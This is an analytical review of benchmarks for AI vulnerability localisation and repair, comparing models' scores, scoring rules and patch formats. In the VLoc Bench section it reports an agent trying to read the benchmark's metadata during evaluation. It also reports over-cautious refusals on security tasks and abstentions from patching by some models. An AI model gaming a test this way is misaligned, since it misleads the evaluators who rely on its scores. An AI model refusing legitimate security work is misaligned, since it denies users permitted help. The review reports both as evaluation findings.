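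Specialised tools were no help to an older model. Wang, Liu and Xiao gave GPT-4 four static analysers, programs that look for mistakes in code without running it, on 50 Python cases from their *CVE-Bench*. None raised the repair rate much, and some lowered it. The authors suggest that GPT-4 didn't know how to use them well, and that each call used up one of a limited number of steps. (Web access and a full git history are a different matter, because they can lead an agent straight to the published fix.)

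### Build instructions and the form of the PoC

Le and colleagues changed one input at a time while keeping the model, the agent and the bugs fixed. They assembled 112 security-relevant bugs from 84 projects and ran Claude Sonnet 4 on them in OpenCode, an open-source agent. Every prompt included a bug description. The first experiment added the same scripts the evaluator uses to build the project and run its regression tests. The second kept those scripts and added the PoC. The table gives PoC pass rates, with the share of patches that passed the developer's tests in brackets.

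| Language | Bugs | Description only | Plus build and test instructions | Plus PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% (28.0%) | 92.0% (36.0%) | 92.0% (36.0%) |
| Go | 62 | 72.6% (40.3%) | 69.4% (41.9%) | 95.2% (48.4%) |
| Rust | 25 | 80.0% (56.0%) | 84.0% (56.0%) | not tested |

The build instructions raised the C/C++ rate by 20 points and hardly affected the other languages. Nearly all Go and Rust projects build with standard commands, such as `go build` and `cargo build`, so an agent can guess them. C and C++ projects use many different build systems and custom scripts, and an agent can't check its patch without building the program. This explanation is convincing, but the 20 points represent only five bugs in a single run, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

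The PoC made the biggest difference in Go, where the number of patches that passed it rose from 43 to 59 of 62. Le and colleagues attribute the gain to reading the PoC, which in Go is a short program that calls the vulnerable code and so reveals which function fails and with what arguments. But the agent could also run the PoC, and the benchmark later used the same PoC to score the patch, so some of the gain may again come from feedback from the scoring test. The results on the developer's tests, which the agent never saw, support this reading. Only four more patches passed those tests, compared with 16 more that passed the PoC. Maintainers may also not have such a PoC, since the researchers had to write 37 of the 62 themselves where the public report had none.

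In C and C++, the PoC made no difference, and Le and colleagues conclude that an opaque binary file gives a model little useful information. This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, because the model had already passed 23 of the 25 cases without the PoC and the prompt already contained a crash stack that pointed to the fault. The researchers also list only 10 of the 25 PoCs as binary files, with another 10 as text and five as C source code. A binary PoC might still be useful to an agent with no crash report, because running the program on it under a sanitizer would produce one.

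These details rarely appear next to published scores. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found none that controlled the form of the PoC or measured the effect of build instructions. SEC-bench, for example, places build scripts in the container but doesn't document what the agent is told about them. Le and colleagues recommend publishing the full prompt and tool list, and reporting scores with and without aids such as PoCs. The 20-point swing in C and C++ is enough to justify this, because it is larger than the gap between many models on a leaderboard.

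### The same 20 flaws described in three ways

Gatti Pinheiro's CVE-Bench, which *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* describes, varies the description of each flaw instead of adding aids. Its 20 Python CVEs all have compact fixes, and about half involve some form of injection, such as path traversal or SQL injection. Each flaw comes in three versions:

- **Advisory:** the full published advisory.
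- **Diagnose:** a report of what an attacker can do, with no file, function or code.
- **Locate:** the exact file and function, with at most a hint of what is wrong.

The agent can list, read, search and edit files and run the project's tests with pytest, but it has no shell. Gatti Pinheiro left the shell out to make cheating harder and concedes that this may handicap some models. A run lasts at most 20 turns. The harness then runs a hidden security test and the project's regression tests, and a patch must pass both. Many of the original fixes came without tests, so Claude Sonnet wrote the security tests from the advisory, the old code and the fix. Gatti Pinheiro checked that each one failed before the fix and passed after it.

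Three OpenAI models and two from Poolside, another AI developer, each attempted every version once in May 2026, for 300 runs in total.

| Model | Advisory | Diagnose | Locate | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 11 | 8 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| All models, of 100 | 49 | 39 | 36 | 124 of 300 |

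Every model solved fewer flaws when given only a location than when given the advisory. Gatti Pinheiro takes this as a sign that models struggle to recognise dangerous code unaided, which fits the drop in PatchEval when the knowledge block was removed. But each model was tested on only 20 flaws in each version, so the differences between versions are within noise for each model. GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better on the diagnose version than on the advisory version.

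The evidence for a difference between developers is also weaker than reported. Gatti Pinheiro reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano each beat both Laguna models at the 5% significance level, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.040. Those values match a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.03 for the two comparisons with Laguna M.1, but 0.055 and 0.08 for those with Laguna XS.2. The calculation also treats three versions of one flaw as separate tasks, which probably overstates the evidence. Models from the same developer are indistinguishable, although GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times as much per run as GPT-5.4 mini.

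The records of individual runs are more informative than the ranking. In some, the model found the right place and then moved on to other code. One flaw let users log in through the identity service Auth0 with an unverified email address, and adding two lines would have fixed it. GPT-5.5 opened the correct file on turn 3, concluded that the problem must be in a more general login class, and spent several turns reading that class. On turn 14 it searched for `email_verified` and found nothing, because the check was missing and the fix was to add it. It ran out of turns without making an edit.

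Other runs ended halfway through a repair. For a denial-of-service flaw in python-multipart, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that the parser needed limits on the number and size of headers, but on its last turn it added settings for those limits without code to enforce them. GPT-5.5 and Laguna M.1 each made no edits in between 16 and 20 of their 60 runs.

These failures depend partly on the 20-turn limit. *Vul4Py* allows 100 steps, and Le and colleagues allow 500 turns. GPT-5.5 also repaired 81% of PatchEval-Verified in OpenAI's Codex agent, compared with 60% here even with the full advisory. The flaws differ, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but with a larger budget and a fuller set of tools, the models would probably have completed some of the unfinished repairs. The Laguna models also wasted turns because they had no shell. In 22 of their 120 runs, they tried to call a shell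 tool that didn't exist, sometimes for several turns in a row.

More turns would not necessarily fix the patches that only look complete. In JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, the flaw was an overly broad exemption from a check against forged requests. GPT-5.4 mini found the right file but tightened the wrong exemption. Its patch passed every regression test and failed only the hidden security test. In other runs, the model closed one route of attack and left others open, then stopped because all the tests it could see had passed. Gatti Pinheiro considers this the most dangerous kind of failure, since a maintainer who relied on the same visible tests would probably ship the patch. Giving the agent the security test would have exposed these errors during the run, but it would also have provided the kind of feedback that sharply raised scores in PatchEval.

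Five of the hidden tests initially rejected valid fixes for differing from the maintainers' approach. Gatti Pinheiro corrected them on 28 May 2026, which raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, or about two to four runs out of 60. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the differences between the OpenAI and Poolside models became statistically significant at the 5% level only after the correction.

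## Scoring where the flaw is

To score localisation, benchmark designers must decide where each flaw is, and many vulnerabilities have more than one defensible location. They can score repair without making that decision.

### What counts as the location

The main choice is whether to score the trigger site, where the unsafe operation happens, or the patch site. In the caption library, these could be in different functions or even different files. A sanitizer's crash stack leads to the trigger site, but a maintainer needs the patch site, since a check added at the point of the crash can leave the cause in place.

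VLoc Bench scores against the patch site. Priyanshu and colleagues chose it because it is where a defender has to work, and because anyone can recover it from the fix commit, which lists the changed files. Identifying the trigger site usually requires analyzing the program. AutoTrace, a benchmark they survey as related work, makes that analysis the task by giving the system the fix commit and asking it to name the statements that trigger the flaw.

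Benchmarks also differ in whether the model must name a file, a function or a line. A file is the easiest to score, but a correct file of 5,000 lines still leaves a lot to read. A function narrows the search, and a line is the most useful answer for someone writing a patch. But lines are awkward to score. For example, the caption patch adds two lines and changes no existing ones, so the scorer has to pick a neighbouring line as the location of the flaw.

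A data-flow path is the route an attacker's input takes through the program. In the caption library, it runs from the code that reads `len`, through the call to `read_caption`, to the `memcpy`. A path is useful because it covers both places where the check could go. According to the same survey, CWE-Bench-Java requires such paths for 120 Java vulnerabilities and gives the model only the type of weakness. (CWE-Bench-Java is unrelated to CWE-bench by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.) VulnGym has 408 cases from 23 repositories and supplies the advisory text, and the model has to name the entry point, the dangerous operation and the trace between them.

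### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a fix changed three files, and a model submits two files, one of which is right. Precision is the share of submitted files that are right, here 1/2. Recall is the share of the true files that the model found, here 1/3. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.4

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A model that lists every file in a large repository has perfect recall but almost no precision, so its F1 is close to zero.

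F1 can still give similar scores to very different answers. If the model in the example leaves out its wrong file, it scores 0.5. If it submits ten files that include all three true ones, it scores 0.46. The first answer would give a maintainer one true file and no false leads, while the second would give all three true files mixed with seven false leads.

### How VLoc Bench works

VLoc Bench, published in September 2026, has 500 tasks from 290 repositories. Each task comes from a GitHub security advisory and includes snapshots of the project from just before and just after the fix. Go projects make up 43% of the tasks, Java projects built with Maven 21%, and JavaScript projects 18%. Nearly all the rest are Python or Rust projects. The tasks cover 147 types of weakness, and 78% have a CVE identifier.

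The model's only clue to the flaw is the standard CWE description, which for cross-site scripting states that the product fails to neutralise user input before placing it in a web page. The model can run up to 15 read-only commands to list, search and view files, then must either submit a list of files or declare that it found no vulnerability.

Each command returns at most 2,000 characters unless the model asks for more, so 15 commands at this default limit show it at most 30,000 characters. The median repository is 4.2 MB, more than 100 times as large.

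On the vulnerable snapshot, the score is the F1 between the files a model submits and the files the fix changed, excluding tests, documentation and configuration. A model that submits nothing scores zero. Priyanshu and colleagues calculate the score for each task, then average it over the 500 tasks and three runs.

On the patched snapshot, the model gets the same CWE description and tools, and the right answer is to report nothing. The score is the true negative rate (TNR), the share of patched snapshots for which the model submits no file. For both vulnerable and patched snapshots, the prompt warns the model that the code may already have been patched.

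### The scores

Priyanshu and colleagues tested 27 language models and four static-analysis tools. The table shows a selection.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | TNR on patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 0.310 | 0.221 | 0.229 | 0.279 |
| Antares-3B | 0.298 | 0.219 | 0.223 | 0.034 |
| GPT-5.5, default setting | 0.305 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.192 |
| Antares-1B | 0.268 | 0.221 | 0.209 | 0.008 |
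| GLM-5.2 | 0.226 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.582 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.190 | 0.153 | 0.152 | 0.329 |
| GPT-5 | 0.062 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.743 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.868 |
| Granite-4.0-1B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Semgrep | 0.091 | 0.155 | 0.086 | 0.912 |
| Semgrep, rules for the given CWE | 0.057 | 0.071 | 0.052 | 0.996 |
| CodeQL | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.988 |
| Horusec | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.980 |

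GPT-5.5 had an average F1 of 0.229. It named exactly the right files in 10% of tasks, at least one right file in another 26%, and only wrong files in 48%. In the remaining 16% it named no files, nearly always because it had used up its commands.

In 38.4% of tasks, no model found a single correct file in any run. Large Go and Maven repositories account for most of these tasks. The average F1 across models falls as repositories get larger, from 0.598 in those below 100 KB to 0.058 in those above 10 MB. The severity of the flaw makes almost no difference.

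How well models locate a flaw depends on its type. They locate path traversal relatively well, probably because code that handles file paths is easy to search for. Information exposure is harder to locate, since the leaked data may pass through many ordinary-looking functions.

The better scores are also open to some doubt. In a regression on repository features, the strongest predictor of success was how much of a project's code sits in its five largest files. A model that simply guessed the largest or most central files would benefit from the same feature. Priyanshu and colleagues compare the models with scanners but not with such a guess, so it is unclear how much of the score reflects recognition of the weakness. A shortcut of this kind is plausible, since word counts did surprisingly well in the detection datasets that Risse and colleagues examined.

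Scores for the scanner CodeQL also need careful interpretation, because it usually has to build a project before analysing it, and many snapshots lack what the build requires. According to *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026), CodeQL therefore reported nothing on more than 92% of tasks. Its average F1 on the remaining tasks must be at least 0.29, which is higher than GPT-5.5's overall average, although those tasks may have been unusually easy. The failed builds probably also explain much of CodeQL's near-perfect TNR.

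Semgrep's two results are hard to reconcile. Its recall of 0.155 means it flagged files in at least 15.5% of the vulnerable snapshots, and probably in many more, but it flagged files in only 8.8% of the patched snapshots, which contain nearly the same code. A scanner with fixed rules should give similar results on both, so the scoring for patched code may have differed between scanners and models.

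### Who built Antares

Antares is a family of small language models that Cisco trained for this task. The largest has 3 billion parameters and outscores GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. Cisco released the two smaller models in July 2026, as Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reported.

The same Cisco team built VLoc Bench. Cisco says existing benchmarks did not measure what Antares does. That is a reasonable motive for building a new one, but Antares trained for almost exactly the test on which it does well. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and gets a reward for good attempts, Antares searched repositories with the same tools and received a reward for matching the labelled files. Vijay and colleagues checked that no training task came from the benchmark, but Antares had still trained on the format, which was new to GPT-5.5.

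The training also explains the TNR of 0.034. Every training repository contained a known vulnerability, and part of the reward discouraged the model from declaring a repository clean too early, so Antares almost never reports that code is clean. Vijay and colleagues report only the scores on vulnerable code, but the team did publish the low TNR, which reflects poorly on its own model, in the later benchmark paper, which has most of the same authors.

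Outsiders can check Antares-1B's score of 0.209 but not Antares-3B's 0.223, because Cisco has kept Antares-3B for internal use, at least for now.

The skill seems to transfer. Vijay and colleagues tested Antares-3B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of ordinary Python bugs where the model must use the text of a GitHub issue to find the files to change. It reached an F1 of 0.665, close to the scores of models trained for that task. The gap between 0.665 and 0.223 suggests how much a description of the actual problem helps, although the repositories and agent software also differ.

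### Newer models and larger budgets

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.284, higher than any model in the table, when Vijay and colleagues ran it on the same tasks in May 2026. They used Claude Code, set no limit on commands and let the model delegate work to other agents. They discarded and repeated 12 runs in which the agent tried to read the benchmark's metadata. The evaluation cost about $1,658, compared with $141 for GPT-5.5 in the standard setup and less than $1 for Antares-3B. Priyanshu and colleagues left Anthropic's models out of their table because of the cost.

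Neither paper has scores for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which do well on other benchmarks. The results therefore describe models from the first half of 2026, and 0.284 does not establish a limit on what current models can do. GPT-5 scored 0.048 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.221 in the same setup, so a new generation can make a large difference. Part of the increase may come from fewer refusals, since Priyanshu and colleagues note that GPT-5 was cautious about security tasks that could also help attackers.

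A larger command budget alone doesn't explain the higher score. When Vijay and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's budget from 15 to 30 commands, its F1 improved slightly. At 100 commands, its F1 dropped sharply, apparently because the model collected more candidates than it could sort out.

The order of Antares-3B and GPT-5.5 means little, because changing the instructions shifts scores by about as much as the models at the top of the table differ. Telling Antares-3B to look at the layout of the repository before searching raised its F1 from 0.223 to 0.231, just above GPT-5.5's 0.229. With a further optimised setup and 25 commands, it reached 0.235.

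### Does silence on patched code show recognition?

A model can get a perfect true negative rate (TNR) without being able to find vulnerabilities. Granite-4.0-1B, the model from which Antares-1B was trained, never submitted a file on patched code, but it also found nothing on vulnerable code. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that TNR also counts a run as correct if the model ran out of commands, refused the task or hit a technical error.

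A more informative check is whether a model submits no file more often after the fix than before it. The benchmark paper gives these figures for ten models but doesn't put them side by side. The next table does this for seven of them, with each figure given as a share of tasks.

| Model | Vulnerable code | Patched code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 19% or 28%, depending on the setting |
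| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70% | 75% |
| Antares-3B | 2% | 3% |
| CodeScout-14B | 59% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 75% |

Most of these models responded in much the same way before and after the flaw was fixed. Qwen3.5-122B has a TNR of 0.750, meaning it reported nothing on 75% of the patched snapshots, but it also reported nothing on 70% of the vulnerable ones. Antares-3B reports files almost every time, whether or not the flaw is there, so a team that ran it on patched code would nearly always get a false lead, or at least a lead to something other than the flaw on record.

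GLM-5.2 is the exception. It reported nothing twice as often after the fix as before it. It may have recognised many of the fixes, but more of its runs on patched code may also have ended in errors, which can't be ruled out from the published numbers.

This comparison still assumes that a patched repository has no flaws left to report, which nobody has checked. A fix removes one recorded flaw, but the model gets only a general description of the weakness. "Improper input validation", the CWE for 45 of the tasks, could easily apply to several places in a large web application. If a model finds a second, unrecorded flaw, the benchmark counts it as a false positive on the patched code and as a wrong answer on the vulnerable code.

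Priyanshu and colleagues concede this and plan to check such findings by hand or with PoCs. Until they do, a low TNR shows that a model reports many flaws, but not how often those reports are wrong. The 38.4% of tasks that no model solved have the same problem, since some of the files scored as wrong may contain real flaws of the right type.

### When a sensible answer scores zero

The patch-site rule creates further errors, because a flaw can often be fixed in more than one file. If the caption library's maintainers add the length check where the program reads `len`, a model that names only the file with `read_caption` scores zero, even though it has found the unsafe copy and a check there would also stop the overflow.

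Vijay and colleagues give a real example, although they use it to make a different point. Fickling is a Python library that inspects pickle files, which can carry executable code, before a program loads them. CVE-2026-22607 concerns its incomplete rules for recognising dangerous content. The fix changed `fickle.py`, which interprets the pickle file, and `analysis.py`, which holds the rules. Antares-3B named both files and scored 1.0.

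GPT-5.5 named `analysis.py` and `loader.py` and scored 0.5. The search record shows that `loader.py` runs the safety check and loads the pickle if the check passes. That arguably makes it the trigger site, where a malicious file that the rules missed does its damage. Vijay and colleagues describe it as a wrapper that GPT-5.5 should have looked past. GPT-5.5's answer is less useful than Antares's for someone writing the patch, but it isn't clearly half wrong about where the danger lies.

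The labels can also include files that have nothing to do with the flaw. VLoc Bench labels every implementation file that the fix changed, if the patch touches no more than 50 files, and nobody separated the fixes from unrelated edits by hand. The median task has three labelled files, and 14.8% of tasks have ten or more. In PatchEval, where researchers did separate them, 88% of the runnable cases have a fix in a single file. The two benchmarks differ in languages and selection rules, but unrelated edits probably account for part of the gap. Labelling files that contain only unrelated edits lowers the recall of models that leave them out.

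All of these problems lower scores, so the models are probably somewhat better at finding vulnerable code than their F1 suggests, though how much better is unknown. The problems affect the ranking less, because every model is scored against the same labels.

### Line-level scores in T2L-ARVO

*From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) scores how well models locate flaws at the level of single lines. Its benchmark, T2L-ARVO, has 50 C and C++ crashes from ARVO, ten from each of five families of error. The even split gives rare errors a lot of weight. Failures in the runtime environment, which are the hardest to locate, make up 0.3% of ARVO but a fifth of the benchmark.

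The agent gets much more help than in VLoc Bench. It can run the program on the crashing input and read the sanitizer report, the crash stack and debugger output. It then proposes candidate locations, each with a file and a line range.

Xi and colleagues report two scores. Detection measures whether the agent flagged the right chunk of code (roughly a function). Localisation is the share of the patch's lines that the agent's candidates cover.

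| Model and setup | Detection | Localisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic agent | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5, several parallel lines of reasoning | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, basic agent | 37.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, several parallel lines of reasoning | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5, no crash evidence | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These percentages are much higher than the F1 scores in VLoc Bench, even though a line is a far smaller target than a file. One reason is the crash evidence. Another is that localisation is scored on recall alone, so wrong candidates aren't penalised. The parallel setup runs several lines of reasoning from the same evidence and pools their candidates. Extra guesses can raise recall but never lower it, so the ninefold jump for Qwen3 Next 80B may come more from the number of guesses than from their quality. A precision figure would settle this, but Xi and colleagues don't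 report one.

In one published run, the agent scored 100% for localisation because it covered all the changed lines, but 0% under a stricter rule that requires the exact start and end of each range. A useful measure would be less generous than the first rule but more lenient than the second, since a developer doesn't care if a range starts two lines early.

The agent in that run could also call the scoring tool before it finished. Its instructions were to compare its candidates with the true patch, refine them if necessary, and compare again. The same kind of feedback greatly raised repair scores in PatchEval, and no maintainer facing a new flaw would have it.

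Without crash evidence, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored zero in all five families, but this is weak evidence about the models. GPT-5 found some correct files in VLoc Bench with only a CWE description, so the zeros suggest that the agent software could not function properly without its main input. Xi and colleagues take the result as proof that their trace analyser is essential, but it shows only that the analyser is essential to their agent.

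### How much the location helps a repair

Wei and colleagues tested how much knowing a flaw's location helps a model write the patch. They gave three models the vulnerable function from each of PatchEval's 230 runnable cases and varied the hint about where in the function the flaw was. The numbers are counts of successful repairs.

| Hint | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
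| None | 43 | 52 | 44 | 46.3 |
| The exact lines that the official patch changed | 50 | 62 | 51 | 54.3 |
| A random line within five lines of them | 41 | 51 | 49 | 47.0 |
| A random line more than five lines away | 36 | 49 | 43 | 42.7 |

The exact lines added eight repairs on average, a gain of 17%. A hint off by up to five lines added almost nothing, though it still pointed to the right part of the function. If the exact lines helped only by directing the model's attention, the inexact hint should have kept more of the benefit. The exact lines probably also help by showing which statements the developers chose to edit, which indicates what kind of fix they made as well as where the flaw is.

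Wrong lines mostly hurt GPT-4.1, which lost seven repairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost three and DeepSeek-R1 lost one. Each model had one attempt per flaw in each setting, so differences of one to three repairs could easily be chance. The gain from exact lines is more convincing because all three models gained seven to ten repairs.

Having to find the function made a larger difference. SWE-agent's repairs fell from 53 to 32, Claude Code's from 43 to 29, and OpenHands's from 49 to 43. With the search included, Claude Code also used more than seven times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and its average cost per flaw rose from $0.85 to $6.40.

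All three agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the agent software. SWE-agent was slightly ahead of OpenHands when given the function but well behind without it.

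## Writing a patch that applies and compiles

A model that has found a flaw still has to return its fix in a format that software can apply to the project's files. In most benchmarks no human reads the answer before scoring, so a correct fix in a malformed patch scores the same as no fix.

### The caption fix as a unified diff

Suppose that `read_caption` starts on line 41 of a file called `caption.c`. As a complete unified diff, the length check looks like this:

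```diff
--- a/caption.c
+++ b/caption.c
@@ -41,6 +41,8 @@
 int read_caption(const char *data, size_t len)
 {
     char caption[64];
+    if (len > sizeof(caption))
+        return -1;
     memcpy(caption, data, len);
     return store_caption(caption, len);
 }
```

The first two lines are the file headers, which name the file before and after the change. The line with the `@@` signs is a hunk header. A hunk is one changed region of the file, and a diff can have many. `-41,6` means the hunk covers six lines of the old file, starting at line 41, and `+41,8` means it covers eight lines of the new file, also starting at line 41.

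In the format GNU defines, every line below the header starts with a one-character marker: a space for an unchanged line, a minus sign for a removed line and a plus sign for an added line. The unchanged lines, called context, show where the change belongs. This hunk has six context lines and two added lines, so the counts are six and eight. The format has no marker for an edited line, so a diff that enlarged the array would remove `char caption[64];` and add `char caption[256];`.

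### What makes git reject a diff

A harness can apply such a diff with `git apply`. According to the Git manual, by default all the context must match the file, and if one hunk doesn't apply, the command leaves every file unchanged.

A small mistake can therefore prevent the caption fix from being applied. If the model writes `+41,7` instead of `+41,8`, the line count in the header no longer matches the lines below it, and git reports a corrupt patch. This mistake is easy to make because the model has to give the line count before writing the lines.

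A patch can fail if the model miscopies the context. If the diff has `memcpy(caption, data, length);` where the file has `len`, git finds no matching line and rejects the patch. Lost whitespace is harder to spot. If the model omits the marker space before `char caption[64];`, git reads the first of the line's four indentation spaces as the marker and looks for a line indented by three, which the file doesn't have. A wrong starting line number does less harm because git searches for the context elsewhere in the file.

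These errors are unrelated to the buffer overflow, and the length check is correct in every case. Git has options for applying patches despite some of these errors. One calculates the line counts from the hunk, another ignores whitespace differences in the context, and a third applies the hunks that work and saves the rest separately. Two harnesses that use different options can therefore score the same answer differently.

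### Three other ways to return a fix

When PatchEval prompts a model directly, the model must return the rewritten function in JSON, a text format for structured data. The harness then replaces the old function with the new one, so the model doesn't need to give line numbers or context. But the model has to write each line break in the code as `\n` and put a backslash before each double quotation mark. It also can't change anything outside the function. *SWE-Tester* (2026), which trains models to write tests, avoids function-only formats because they can't edit imports or global constants. This limit would also rule out a caption fix that defined the maximum length at the top of the file.

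With search-and-replace, the model quotes a passage from the file and gives its replacement. For the caption library, it would quote the `memcpy` line and return the same line with the check above it. This format has no line counts to get wrong, but the quoted passage must match the file exactly and occur only once. According to *CODESTRUCT* (2026), edits usually fail because the passage appears more than once or because its formatting or whitespace doesn't match.

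An agent can instead edit the files directly. The harness then computes the diff against the originals, so the diff is always well formed. The agent's editing tool often still uses search-and-replace or a patch format internally, but if an edit fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again. *CODESTRUCT* counts these recoverable errors separately from runs that end with an empty patch.

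### How often models get the format wrong

In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) tested diff writing separately from repair. They took 1,000 single-file changes from real commits, gave each model the code before and after each change, and asked for the diff, so the model didn't have to find or fix anything.

| Model | Diff is readable | Diff applies | Exact result, unified diff | Exact result, search-and-replace |
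|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 89% | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 84% | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 79% | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 58% | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54% | 28% | 50% | 7% |

The last two columns come from a separate comparison whose prompt also included an example of the format, so some of their values exceed the apply rate.

Most of these models wrote parseable diffs, but many of the diffs didn't apply. The scorer ignored the numbers in hunk headers unless it needed them, so most of these failures probably came from lines that didn't match the file. A strict `git apply` would therefore have rejected more diffs. Search-and-replace worked better than diffs for the larger models but much worse for GPT-4.1 nano.

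GPT-4.1's apply rate fell to 36% when the prompt didn't describe the unified format, because the model often wrote its patches in V4A, a format OpenAI had trained it to use.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to edit Python code in different formats. The copy that rewrote all the code solved 57% of the test problems on average. The copy that wrote standard unified diffs solved 33%, or 38% when the source code came with line numbers. Copies that located each change by quoting the code solved nearly as many as the full rewrite, 54% with a diff-like format and 56% with search-and-replace.

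Cheng and colleagues applied the line-numbered diffs with a patch tool that relied on the line numbers and skipped the context check. Nearly every diff therefore applied, but a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, found extensive damage in the resulting code. A lenient harness can produce broken code where a stricter one would have rejected the diff.

In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026), the security researcher Can Bölük tested 16 models on small bugs planted in files from React, a JavaScript library. The task descriptions stated what was wrong, so the coding itself was easy. OpenAI's patch format was the worst of three editing tools for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with the patch format and 68.3% when Bölük changed only the tool. Bölük designed one of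 the competing tools and used a single codebase, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other projects. Still, a benchmark that used only the patch format would have badly underestimated what Grok Code Fast 1 could do.

### Patches that apply but don't compile

PatchEval includes a patch by Gemini 2.5 Pro for CVE-2024-49750, an information leak in Snowflake's Python connector. The model closed a string with the wrong kind of quotation mark, so the code didn't compile. Wei and colleagues found that directly prompted models were prone to such errors, especially in escaping and formatting, while agents rarely made them. The JSON wrapper may contribute to these errors because it puts a second layer of quotation marks around the code.

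For CVE-2024-45388, a path traversal flaw in Hoverfly, SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a patch that used an undefined variable. Hoverfly is written in Go, whose compiler rejects such code. Python would normally raise an error only when that line ran, so compilation failure rates aren't directly comparable across languages.

A programmer who saw the compiler's message could correct either patch quickly. Errors like these probably explain part of the large gain from feedback in PatchEval.

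### VulnRepairEval

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires models to write the diff themselves. The team, which is different from the Wang, Liu and Xiao who built CVE-Bench, started with 448 Python CVEs, used a language model to search about 2,500 linked web pages for working PoCs, and kept 23 CVEs of nine types.

The prompt contains the full text of the files that the developers' fix changed, but no description of the flaw or indication that there is one. The model must answer with either a raw unified diff or a fixed phrase that means no patch is necessary. The harness tries `git apply` first and then `patch`, an older program that tolerates some mismatch. A repair counts if the PoC works on the original program and fails on the patched one.

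The table shows how each model's 23 attempts ended, based on the results for individual CVEs.

| Model | No patch | Diff didn't apply | Applied, PoC still worked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
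| o4-mini | 13 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 0 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 8 | 15 | 0 |
| All 12 models | 75 | 97 | 84 | 20 |

The largest group consists of diffs that neither `git apply` nor the more lenient `patch` could apply. Eight of the 20 repairs applied only with `patch`, so a harness that used `git apply` alone would have reported 12. The repairs were also concentrated in easy cases. Thirteen fixed one of three flaws in which a program unsafely loads YAML, a configuration format. At least one of those flaws can be fixed just by replacing the dangerous function with a safer one.

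Most of the 97 diffs would have failed even with perfect formatting. Wang and colleagues examined 138 attempts by six models and judged that 92 missed the vulnerable code and 32 had a faulty patch. Gemini 2.5 Pro had ten diffs that didn't apply but only four attempts in the faulty-patch group, so at least six of those diffs also missed the vulnerable code.

The two problems can occur together, as in attempts to patch CVE-2022-21797 in the Python library joblib, which ran user-supplied text as code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's patch applied and stopped the PoC. A small OpenAI model's diff lacked line numbers and didn't apply. The diff from Qwen3 8B Thinking had the wrong context, and its change wouldn't have fixed the flaw anyway.

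DeepSeek V3 returned no patch for 20 of the 23 flaws, but the three patches it wrote all worked. Wang and colleagues blame such abstentions on a conservative bias, which they suspect comes from training. The prompt probably contributes, because it makes declining easy and contains no statement that the code is vulnerable. Models also sometimes abstain because they judge a flaw too minor to patch, as DeepSeek R1 did after noticing the slow regular expression behind CVE-2021-29063.

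Wang and colleagues tried adding the type of weakness, an instruction to reason step by step, or an example of a correctly formatted patch to the prompt. None of these helped consistently, and the example did not significantly improve formatting or repairs.

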